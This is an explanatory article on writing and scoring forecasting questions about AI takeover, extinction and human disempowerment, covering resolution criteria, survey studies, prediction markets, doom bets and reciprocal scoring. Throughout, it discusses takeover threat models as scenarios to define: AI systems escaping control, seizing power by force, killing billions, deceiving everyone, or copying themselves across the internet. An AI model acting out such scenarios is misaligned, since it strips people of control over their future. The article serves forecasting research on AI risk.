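To make clear who is in charge, the writer now requires a formal appointment: "Yes if an AI system holds a cabinet post in any national government." Anyone can check that, but a small country could appoint a chatbot as a minister to get publicity. This would be a *spurious resolution*, in which an event fits the wording but has little to do with the worry behind it. A real question about deaths in the South China Sea had the same weakness, because it was meant to be about political conflict but could have been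 settled by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat.

The last draft is also too narrow, because AI systems could overthrow every government without holding a cabinet post. Anyone can check whether its criterion has been met, but the criterion no longer covers most of the danger.

Gil describes this kind of problem as a gap between the letter and the spirit of a question. On one prediction market, people bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. The department refused to comment, so the market resolved as No. A takeover question that depends on an official announcement could fail in the same way, because AI systems in control of a government could prevent the announcement.

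It happened again in 2026, with a Forecasting Research Institute survey question about government restrictions on the release of advanced AI systems. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

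Gil suggests that looser wording can sometimes work better, as long as a trusted arbiter decides what it was meant to cover. That might help with a question about AI regulation, but after a takeover the arbiter would have to be alive and free to answer honestly.

### Extinction, or a million years of collapse

The institute faced these problems in a study it ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

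The team hoped to stay close to Toby Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several expert interviews, they still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for either, and found lost potential especially difficult. You can't say that humanity has lost its potential without knowing what it could otherwise have achieved. To recognise an unrecoverable dystopia, you have to decide which ways of life are bad enough and then show that people can never escape. Advisers from the worried side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, so the team kept only those.

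Under the final wording, an existential catastrophe happens if humanity goes extinct or if either of these conditions begins before 2100 and lasts continuously for at least a million years:

- the world produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars;
- the human population is below 1 million.

A trillion dollars a year shared among 8 billion people would be $125 each. The population limit keeps the answer from depending on whether a few people survive in a bunker.

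The team also had to define "AI causes" and "human". AI counts as causing a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, believe the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A creature counts as human if it descends from people alive in 2022 through a chain of live births, or could have viable offspring with them. It also counts if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would place it in the genus *Homo*. The disappearance of biological humans isn't a catastrophe if everyone chooses to become digital.

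These criteria make the question very precise, but nobody could resolve it as Yes by waiting for the outcome. After extinction, no human would be left to record the answer. After a collapse, someone would have to keep records for a million years, about three times as long as our species has existed, and a recovery near the end could still change the answer to No. A No would be much easier to resolve, because someone could confirm in 2101 that population and output were still far above the limits. The team could still use the question because they wanted to compare people's forecasts rather than score them.

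Even this careful wording has a gap, because the rules don't specify whose output counts towards the $1 trillion. The same team's question on global economic growth by 2070 excludes production by AI that humans don't control. (For extinction, the team told forecasters to assume that one working-age person survives and produces one good of minimal value.) If the catastrophe question had the same exclusion, a takeover with a booming AI economy could count as a collapse, but without the exclusion it wouldn't.

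### The takeovers that don't count

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse or the population to fall so low in a typical takeover. He expected the economy to expand massively and whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

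In one of his scenarios, AI systems escape human control and seize the world by force, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people. They leave the survivors a tiny fraction of all resources, which is still enough to support a very large population. In another, people grant AI systems legal rights. The AI systems compete peacefully in the economy, mostly respect property and eventually earn most of the world's wealth and power. Humanity loses control of its future in both scenarios, but the study's question would resolve No, assuming that AI output counts towards world GDP.

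Greenblatt suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He added a second condition, that either nobody had chosen these systems as humanity's successors or they were so badly misaligned that the people who chose them would regret it. This test is much closer to the meaning of disempowerment, but it's harder to resolve because it concerns an ability that AI systems might never use. It also requires judging what people would regret if they knew how things had turned out.

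The Forecasting Research Institute's team welcomed the suggestion and agreed that AI control of resources and power was the main thing to define carefully. In its summary of the study, the institute also acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

The team had some evidence that their wording covered most of what the worried group feared. They had also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe, the stricter definition, was 25% at the start of the study and 20% at the end, so most of the mass death they expected would apparently have met that definition too. If it had covered only a quarter of their fears, their total probability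 for the outcomes they feared would have been around 80%. Greenblatt noted that the worried group seemed to disagree with him.

This check can't detect a takeover that kills few people, because that wouldn't count under either wording. One worried participant lowered their forecast during the study because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so they may have been just as afraid of losing control as before.

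Changing the outcome also changed how far apart the groups seemed. By the end of the study, the medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. For a broader set of outcomes that also included AI halving the population or making people's lives very bad, they were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of about five. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of this broader set occurring within the next thousand years.

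Greenblatt's later *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people alive, on average. On those estimates, a question that required extinction would exclude about three-quarters of takeovers. A lower death threshold would include more of them, but how many more depends on how deaths are distributed. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If that's right, thresholds of 20% and 90% dead would include nearly the same takeovers, but the choice would matter a lot if death tolls between those levels were common.

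The notes also define takeover more narrowly than Greenblatt's earlier scenarios did. Misaligned AI systems have to seize effectively all power, and power gained by trading with people doesn't count if the systems largely keep their side of the deals. The peaceful scenario, in which AI systems earn their wealth and power, may therefore no longer count as a takeover. Even someone who has thought about the subject for years can draw the boundary differently at different times, so a question writer can't assume that forecasters agree on it.

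### Six premises instead of one question

Another approach is to split the danger into steps and ask about each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote about the results of giving his premises to superforecasters in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

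The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and have *strategic awareness*, meaning roughly that they understand what they could gain by having power over people and the world. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023, after they had discussed the questions with one another.

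| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 90% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth deploying | 58% | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
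| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 5% | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |

Asking several questions, rather than a single one about catastrophe, makes it easier to see where people disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the difficulty of making AI safe, but much more optimistic that failures would stay small.

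The definitions still caused problems. One superforecaster gave two answers to every question because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Carlsmith averaged them to get one number per question, but the average doesn't answer the question under either meaning. If the two answers had been 10% and 90%, for example, the average of 50% would have made a confident person look unsure. Choosing one meaning and asking again would have been better.

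The superforecasters also thought there was an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith points out that both numbers can be right, since a system could meet one definition without meeting the other. But he isn't sure that the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap. Whether someone thinks the superforecasters expected very powerful AI soon could therefore depend on which number they saw.

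The final premise is more a value judgment than a forecast. If AI systems permanently took all power from humans but everyone lived comfortably, two people could agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. No later event could settle the disagreement. Before their group discussion, individual superforecasters gave this premise probabilities ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith considers the question largely ethical, and gives this as another reason not to defer to the superforecasters.

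It makes a real difference to the result. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.2%.

With Carlsmith's 95% for the final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the estimate would be about 0.5%, even though nobody would have changed their mind about what AI will do. Carlsmith's own six probabilities multiply to about 5%. A question writer can keep judgments about the final premise out of the forecast by asking only whether disempowerment occurs and letting readers decide how bad it would be.

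When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times what their separate answers imply. Part of the reason may be that multiplying the medians for each premise doesn't generally give the median overall probability. For example, three forecasters might consider two premises. One gives them 100% and 10%, another gives 10% and 100%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. Their overall probabilities are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median is 10%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%.

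Some individual answers were also inconsistent. One superforecaster's six numbers multiply to about 0.4%, but the same person put the overall chance at 15%. That is higher than the 4% their first five answers imply for disempowerment, so the 15% can't have been an answer to the question as Carlsmith wrote it. They may have been thinking of a broader catastrophe. Splitting a danger into steps doesn't guarantee that forecasters keep the same danger in mind throughout.

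### Asking about control directly

Rosenberg and colleagues also tried a much simpler question in their 2023 study. They asked by what year, if ever, participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI's power over people would also have to match or exceed the power people had over other species in 2023.

The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "Never". Yet the groups almost agreed on the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Sceptics thought people might remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks, that AI would take longer to master physical work, and that companies or governments might not deploy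 powerful AI widely.

The question includes takeovers with few deaths, and it could include a gradual loss of influence in which nobody seizes power. It doesn't require the result to be bad, so forecasters don't have to make a moral judgement. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind AI becoming the primary force.

But the question would be very hard to resolve. "Primary force" has no agreed measure, and the comparison with other species doesn't help much. Humans can destroy a forest but can't get rid of rats, so it's unclear how much power we had over other species in 2023. The question also asks when each participant will personally agree with the statement, so two people could give different years because they have different standards for power. Given the sceptics' reasons, most of the 405-year gap probably reflects different expectations about AI, but nobody can tell exactly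 how much.

### Testing a draft question

The table applies three of the study's questions to specific futures to show what their wording covers. It assumes that AI output counts towards world GDP and that everything happens before 2100 unless stated otherwise.

| What happens | Existential catastrophe | AI kills over 60% of people within five years | AI displaces humans as the primary force |
|---|---|---|---|
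| AI systems kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and kill 2 billion people, and the economy booms | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems peacefully earn most of the world's wealth and power | No | No | Probably |
| AI systems kill all but 500,000 people, then restore the population 1,000 years later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 70% of people, and the survivors recover | No | Yes | No |
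| Everyone chooses to become digital | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the first future gets the same clear answer in every column. A question writer who cares about the second future should not use either of the first two questions, however precise.

Before publishing a question about takeover or disempowerment, its writer should go through these checks:

1. List some futures that should count and some that shouldn't before writing any rules. Ask someone with different views about AI to add to both lists, then see whether the wording gives the intended answer for each.
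2. Imagine that everyone survives in comfort but has no say in what happens. Decide whether this is a Yes.
3. Imagine that AI systems take control and people win it back. State how long the loss of control has to last. A year is short enough to check but would include temporary defeats, while "permanently" would exclude them but nobody could confirm it.
4. Imagine that a dictator or terrorist group uses AI to do the damage. In a question about AI disasters, Rosenberg and colleagues excluded the use of AI drones in Ukraine because similar violence could have happened without AI. They did include a terrorist who used AI to build a far more dangerous biological weapon than they could otherwise have obtained.
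5. Imagine that people give up power willingly, by voting for it or selling it. Decide whether their consent makes a difference, and whether it still counts if AI systems persuaded them.
6. Imagine that humans and AI gradually merge. Several sceptics in the 2023 study thought that this might happen in a way that didn't fit the questions. Define "human" and "AI system" so that somebody could still give an answer.
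7. Imagine that the source named in the rules closes, stops publishing, refuses to comment or comes under AI control. Name a replacement, and don't rely on two sources that would fail for the same reason.
8. Check the dates. "By 2100" could mean that AI systems have control at the end of 2099 or that they had it at any time before then.
9. Remove words such as "catastrophe" and "dystopia" unless the rules define them by events. Otherwise, forecasters will be giving their moral opinions as well as their predictions.
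10. Consider an unfamiliar term if the obvious one has too many meanings. The institute used "administrative disempowerment" in a question that also appeared as Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* Few people already have a firm idea of what that means, so they are more likely to read the definition.
11. Draft the sentence that will report the result, and make sure that it matches the question. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the institute's panel of AI experts, describes a case where it didn't. The institute had reported a result as the probability of rapid AI progress, but it had really asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose it.

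## Asking the question on a forecasting platform

Forecasting platforms host many questions about AI causing extinction or escaping human control. But for the worst outcomes, they have almost no way to reward a forecaster who correctly answers Yes.

### Three live questions

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) showed a 1% chance in late October 2026, based on 168 forecasters. The five years begin when Metaculus resolves a separate question on the date of the first general AI system. The median forecast for that date was November 2030, so the five years would end in November 2035, just before the scheduled resolution on 1 January 2036. If AGI arrives even a few months later than the median forecast, Metaculus will have to postpone the resolution.

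A No would be easy to score, but a Yes would normally leave nobody to record it, as with any question about extinction. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* allows an exception because it borrows a Metaculus definition that counts only biological humans known to "the entities operating Metaculus". If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, the question would resolve Yes and the winners could still collect, as its creator points out, but few people who worry about extinction have that scenario in mind.

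The Metaculus question *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die. In October 2025, the median of 71 forecasts was February 2046. No forecaster can ever receive a score, because there is a date to score against only if everyone has died. The question is therefore really a survey, despite its 2250 closing date.

Manifold, where users bet play money called mana, also has questions about much smaller events. Its question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves Yes if an AI system escapes control in 2026 and directly causes over $100 million in damage. In May 2026 the price was 25%, with 26 traders. Misuse by people doesn't count, and neither does harm from a system working as designed. The incident must be public by 31 December, so one that a company first reveals in January wouldn't count. Apart from that deadline,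 a Yes would be no harder to pay out than a No. But the rules count any AI that "operates in ways not intended by its developers", so a faulty trading program could qualify without threatening human control.

| Question | Forecast | People | Can Yes earn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct five years after AGI | 1% (October 2026) | 168 | Only if something other than biological humans can collect |
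| Date of an AI-caused extinction | February 2046 (October 2025) | 71 | No date can, with the same exception |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million in 2026 | 25% (May 2026) | 26 | Yes |

### What a correct Yes is worth

Suppose two people bet on a catastrophe and settle up when the question resolves. The trader on the Yes side risks *q* dollars to win 1 − *q*, and thinks the catastrophe has probability *p*. A dollar in the catastrophe is worth only *u* of a normal dollar, because there is less to buy or because the trader will probably be dead. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result, breaks even when

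*p* × *u* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Solving for the price gives

*q* = *pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 20% and *u* = 0.1, the price is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. With *u* = 0, it is zero. On most markets, traders pay when they buy a share, so they should offer at most *pu*, which is 2% here.

In terms of odds, the market odds are the trader's real odds multiplied by *u*, so if *u* is 0.1, real odds of 1 to 4 become market odds of 1 to 40. This means we can't work out what traders believe from the price alone. A price of 5% could come from traders who believe 5% and value money normally, traders who believe 34% and have a *u* of 0.1, or traders who believe 84% and have a *u* of 0.01.

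Money also loses value in very good futures. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have an incentive to answer No, because a prize would be worth less to them if they were already unimaginably rich.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, but points have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes *p*, reports *r*, and cares *u* times as much about points in the catastrophe as about points otherwise. Under the log score, they want to make

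*pu* × log *r* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *r*)

as large as possible. The best report is *r* = *pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*), the same as the price. When points only matter to survivors, *u* is zero. Someone who believes 20% and reports it then has an 80% chance of earning 68 points, for an average of 54. Reporting 1% raises the average to 79.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because points aren't worth the same to the forecaster in every outcome. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment from Metaculus recommending the lowest possible probability of extinction. The post warns that forecasters may take such advice seriously, or may not try very hard to be accurate on these questions.

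Prices haven't fallen to zero. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of questions on the two platforms, found a Manifold market that in early 2025 put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 5%. Some traders must have been expressing an opinion even though they couldn't profit from being right. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls". They can still be informative, but people usually trust markets over polls because traders who are wrong lose money to traders who are right, and in these markets traders who correctly bet on extinction can't collect.

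Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to cause extinction, tried to fix this with an early-closing market on the same event. It resolves as "not applicable" in 2027, but traders who bought Yes can sell at a profit before then if the price has risen. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported a price of 13%, compared with 5% for the ordinary market. Better incentives to buy Yes may explain some of the gap, but Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views. And because the market never resolves based on whether the event happens, traders are only predicting what other traders will think.

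Markets on smaller disasters have a milder version of the problem. Commenting on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky wrote that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. The market can pay Yes holders only if AI kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves Manifold running. A trader who thinks that combination unlikely might sell Yes despite being very worried about AI.

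### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is for the optimist to pay at the start and get the money back, with extra, if the world survives. This lets the pessimist spend the money while it's still worth something.

The economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet like this with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the full terms, given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), the world hasn't ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky would therefore lose if AI took over but kept some people alive, or if everything looked normal because an AI was deceiving everyone.

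Doubling the money looks like even odds on the end of the world, but Caplan also has to wait 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, meaning 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to $129 in that time anyway. Interest would then explain $29 of the extra $100. If the rest is the price of the risk, the break-even probability *p* solves

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*),

where *r* is the real interest rate.

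| Real interest rate | $100 after 13 years | Extra $100 explained by interest | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | $29 | 35% |
| 5% | $189 | $89 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | All of it | About zero |

Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. That's right from his side, and the table may make the bet look more informative than it is. Yudkowsky pays him only if the world survives, but if Caplan had invested the $100 instead, he could also enjoy the proceeds only if the world survived. So whatever he thinks of AI, he should compare the $200 with what the investment would earn.

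The pessimist can also take out a bank loan instead of betting, because extinction would cancel that debt too. Commenters on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* raised this objection to a larger bet. In 2024 Vasco, who wrote the post, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027, which works out at about 21% a year above inflation. One commenter thought Colbourn would do better to borrow €10,000 elsewhere and repay about €15,000, however likely extinction was.

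Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, although he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% interest. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and thought PauseAI could do more than twice as much good with the money in 2024 as in 2028. These are sensible reasons to bet, but they make the bet a poor measure of his probability. In his comments, he put his chance of not having to repay at about 50%, a figure you couldn't have worked out from the terms.

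Repayment is also hard to guarantee. Vasco needed to receive at least 60% of the promised amount to do better than investing in shares at a 5% real return, and trusted Colbourn to pay. Others considered using Colbourn's house as security, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Locking up the repayment in advance would defeat the purpose, because a pessimist who receives $100 but has to set aside $200 has less to spend before the end.

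These bets can show that both bettors are sincere, and they pay the pessimist before the predicted catastrophe. But they haven't created a market. Caplan (2026) announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, paying $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030, and wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since the first.

### Waiting for an answer

Long waits discourage traders on the No side as well. Someone who could buy No on a market about extinction by 2100 may be sure of winning and still prefer to invest the money elsewhere. If the market pays no interest, a No share that pays $1 in *T* years is worth at most 1 / (1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars today, where *r* is the annual interest rate available elsewhere. At 5% interest, that is about 86 cents for a three-year wait. The price of Yes could therefore be as high as 14%, or 97% for a market that resolves in 2100,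 without attracting traders who are certain of No.

This pushes prices up, but money would be worthless after extinction, which pushes them down, so a trader who corrects for only one of these effects can't assume the result is accurate. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* mentions both problems in explaining why Manifold's extinction prices aren't very informative. In early 2025, Manifold's prices for AI extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12% or 13%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes this to mean that forecasters don't expect such a disaster between 2060 and 2150. That may be right, but they may also have seen little point in trading on the difference.

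Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, which helps explain why 1,800 of them had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) by October 2025. But they still get no feedback for decades. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, which would take 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, the people who had said roughly 0% would have the better record. A platform that weighted forecasters by their records would therefore give more weight to the wrong people during the period when accurate forecasts mattered.

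### Warnings that change the answer

A forecast of disaster can also be wrong because people act on it. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments do nothing, and a 5% chance if they take precautions. Governments will take precautions only if the published forecast is at least 30%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 30% or more lowers the chance to 5%, and any forecast below 30% leaves it at 40%.

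A more gradual response can allow a correct forecast. If the risk is 40% without precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast leads to precautions that reduce the risk by half a point, a correct forecast *f* satisfies *f* = 40 − *f*/2, which gives about 27%. But a reader who took this as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk.

An alternative is to ask for the probability if nobody takes precautions. Sempere points out that you then can't resolve the question if somebody does. This is awkward for questions about a point of no return, because people ask them largely in the hope of acting on the answers.

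Forecasters who care about the outcome also have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) explains that proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy only for people who ignore the longer-term effects of their predictions. In the first example, a forecaster who knew how governments would respond might publish 30% to make sure they acted, losing some points but preventing most of the risk. This incentive works against the one to report a low number, and an outsider can't tell how much each has moved the median.

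### Which questions to post

Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 study of disagreements about AI risk, also commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions. The compilers sorted the most important questions by what people could usefully do with them. They recommended some for forecasting tournaments and marked others as unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, even though these were phrased as forecasting questions. For the rest, they suggested rough calculations, longer research projects or data gathering. Some questions fell into more than one group.

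The tournament questions included how much computing power the largest AI training run would use by a given year and what share of GDP would go to salaries. The unresolvable ones included how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. Another was how likely the resulting model would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Even if people noticed the copies, they still wouldn't know how likely that outcome had been.

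The compilers considered having a resolution council resolve the question about takeover risk, but thought this would rather defeat the point because the council might not know more than the forecasters. They suggested paying an experienced forecasting group for its estimates on unresolvable questions. The next section covers ways to score such estimates without an outcome.

They admitted the boundary between the two groups was fairly arbitrary, and it depends partly on the platform. Metaculus asks question writers for explicit, rigorous criteria. Manifold lets users post almost anything, and the person who wrote a question often decides the answer. That makes Manifold better for a vague question about AI "going rogue", as long as traders trust its author. Metaculus is better for a question that won't resolve for decades, because nobody has to lock up money. You can make a prepaid bet without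 either platform if you have a counterparty who will pay.

### Reading the numbers

Changes in a forecast can be more informative than its level. If *u* stays the same, market odds rise in proportion to the odds traders believe. With *u* = 0.1, a rise in belief from 20% to 33% doubles both sets of odds and moves the price from 2.4% to 4.8%. Both prices are far too low, but the proportional change in the odds is correct. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests watching for such changes after events like the signing of a treaty.

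Comparing forecasts over time only works if roughly the same people keep forecasting. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction five years after AGI at 7% in early 2025, 2% that October and 1% a year later. They may have become more optimistic, or more optimistic people may have joined. The question had fewer than 200 forecasters, so a cautious reader wouldn't make much of the drop, particularly because the forecast date of AGI moved more than two years closer between June and October 2026.

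Comparing related questions is a useful check, but the result depends on which ones you choose. In 2025 and 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period this century. They gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe, a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and a 22% chance that extinction would follow a fall that large. Multiplying these gives about 0.5% for extinction through AI, which is consistent with the direct forecast of 1% from all causes. But the creator of Manifold's extinction question had earlier multiplied a different set of Metaculus forecasts and got 3.6% for this decade alone, when the direct forecast was 1.4% by 2100.

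The conditions on a question matter too. Metaculus forecasters expect 8.79 billion biological humans five years after AGI, with a range of only 8.4 to 9.28 billion. This is less reassuring than it looks because, as Metaculus' *5 years after AGI* explains, questions in the series assume AGI has not caused extinction unless they state otherwise.

Forecasting platforms are most useful for events after which people can still collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck set up a series of Manifold markets on AI disasters with increasing death tolls before 2029, hoping to learn about the largest ones from the pattern. In early 2025 the price was 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000. These prices are inconsistent, since any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. More trading would fix that error, but it wouldn't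 settle whether small disasters come before a takeover, and some of the people most worried about AI expect very little warning.

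## Scoring forecasts when no outcome can be checked

When events can't settle a question, an organiser can still score forecasters against the opinion of a panel of judges, a rival team, a trader who arrives later, or the forecasters' own group after a year.

### A panel of judges

In 2019 the project Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would rule on questions that were hard to settle by events alone. Its founders gave the example of someone in 2000 predicting that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, could very plausibly have done this by 2020, but nobody had bothered to try. The forecast would be scored as wrong even though the forecaster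 was right about the technology. The council could instead rule on whether someone with 2020 technology and a fixed budget would almost certainly have succeeded.

Forecasting projects could request a ruling from the AI Forecasting Resolution Council through a form, and the council promised to say within a week whether it could take the question. Terraform and Goldhaber published a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 forecasting questions alongside the council. The council began as a trial and doesn't seem to have lasted, though Metaculus still names resolution councils for a few questions.

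A panel could in principle rule that AI systems were able to disempower humanity in a given year, even if no system had attempted it. But the judges may know no more than the forecasters. They have no evidence about takeover comparable to that in the Othello case, where judges could point to harder games that similar programs had already mastered.

Forecasters then have to predict the judges' mistakes as well. Suppose that a panel would recognise the ability 40% of the time if AI had it, and would wrongly announce it 5% of the time if AI didn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of the ability at 20% should forecast a Yes verdict with probability

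0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 12%.

Someone who is certain that AI has the ability should forecast only 40%. A reader who knew the panel's error rates could infer the forecasters' beliefs from these numbers, but nobody knows those rates.

A cheaper option is to check only some of the answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that proper scoring rules still reward honesty when there is only a chance that anyone will check. An organiser could ask forecasters about ten expensive experiments, then pay to run one, chosen at random after the forecasts are in. That would work for the Othello question and for many questions about what AI systems can do in a laboratory, but not for experiments that nobody should run.

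### Predicting the other team

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their prediction is to that median. They learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

This scoring method doesn't obviously encourage anyone to look for the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes three hypothetical forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would answer 0, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer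 alone.

The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that somebody, in this case Anna, will always do the work, and believe that everyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer. They can then match Anna's answer only by doing the work themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

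Recruiting people who care about their reputations helps with the first condition. Meeting the second is a serious problem for AI risk. Careful people who have spent years on the subject disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, so Bob can't assume that hard work will lead Anna to his conclusion.

A second model in the paper makes it possible to see what happens then. Suppose that a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and that both losses grow with the square of the distance. The best forecast is

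*f* = (α × own belief + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π).

If the forecaster expects the others to share their belief, the two terms are the same and honesty is best. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk of takeover is 20%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best forecast is (20 + 3 × 1) / 4, or 5.75%. If they care only about the prize, their best forecast is 1%.

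Karger and colleagues argue that a dissenter who knows something others don't, such as an article in an obscure language, should still use it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That's reasonable for an article, but disagreements about AI risk usually come from people drawing different conclusions from the same articles.

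### The 2021 experiment

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people, recruited through a website for paid surveys, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- 423 people competed for prizes based on how close they came to the real outcomes.
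- 428 people competed for the same prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
- 433 people entered a lottery for the prizes, whatever they forecast.

On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median score was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored on the superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring), and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which accounted for how people spread their probabilities, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring but still better than the lottery.

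This is good evidence that people work harder when their score depends on a skilled panel. It is weaker evidence for two teams predicting each other, which wasn't tested. As Lehmann points out, participants had reason to think the panel was much better at forecasting than they were, so it was a natural stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so they were still trying to match reality, but nobody could be paid for doing that on a question about human extinction by 2100.

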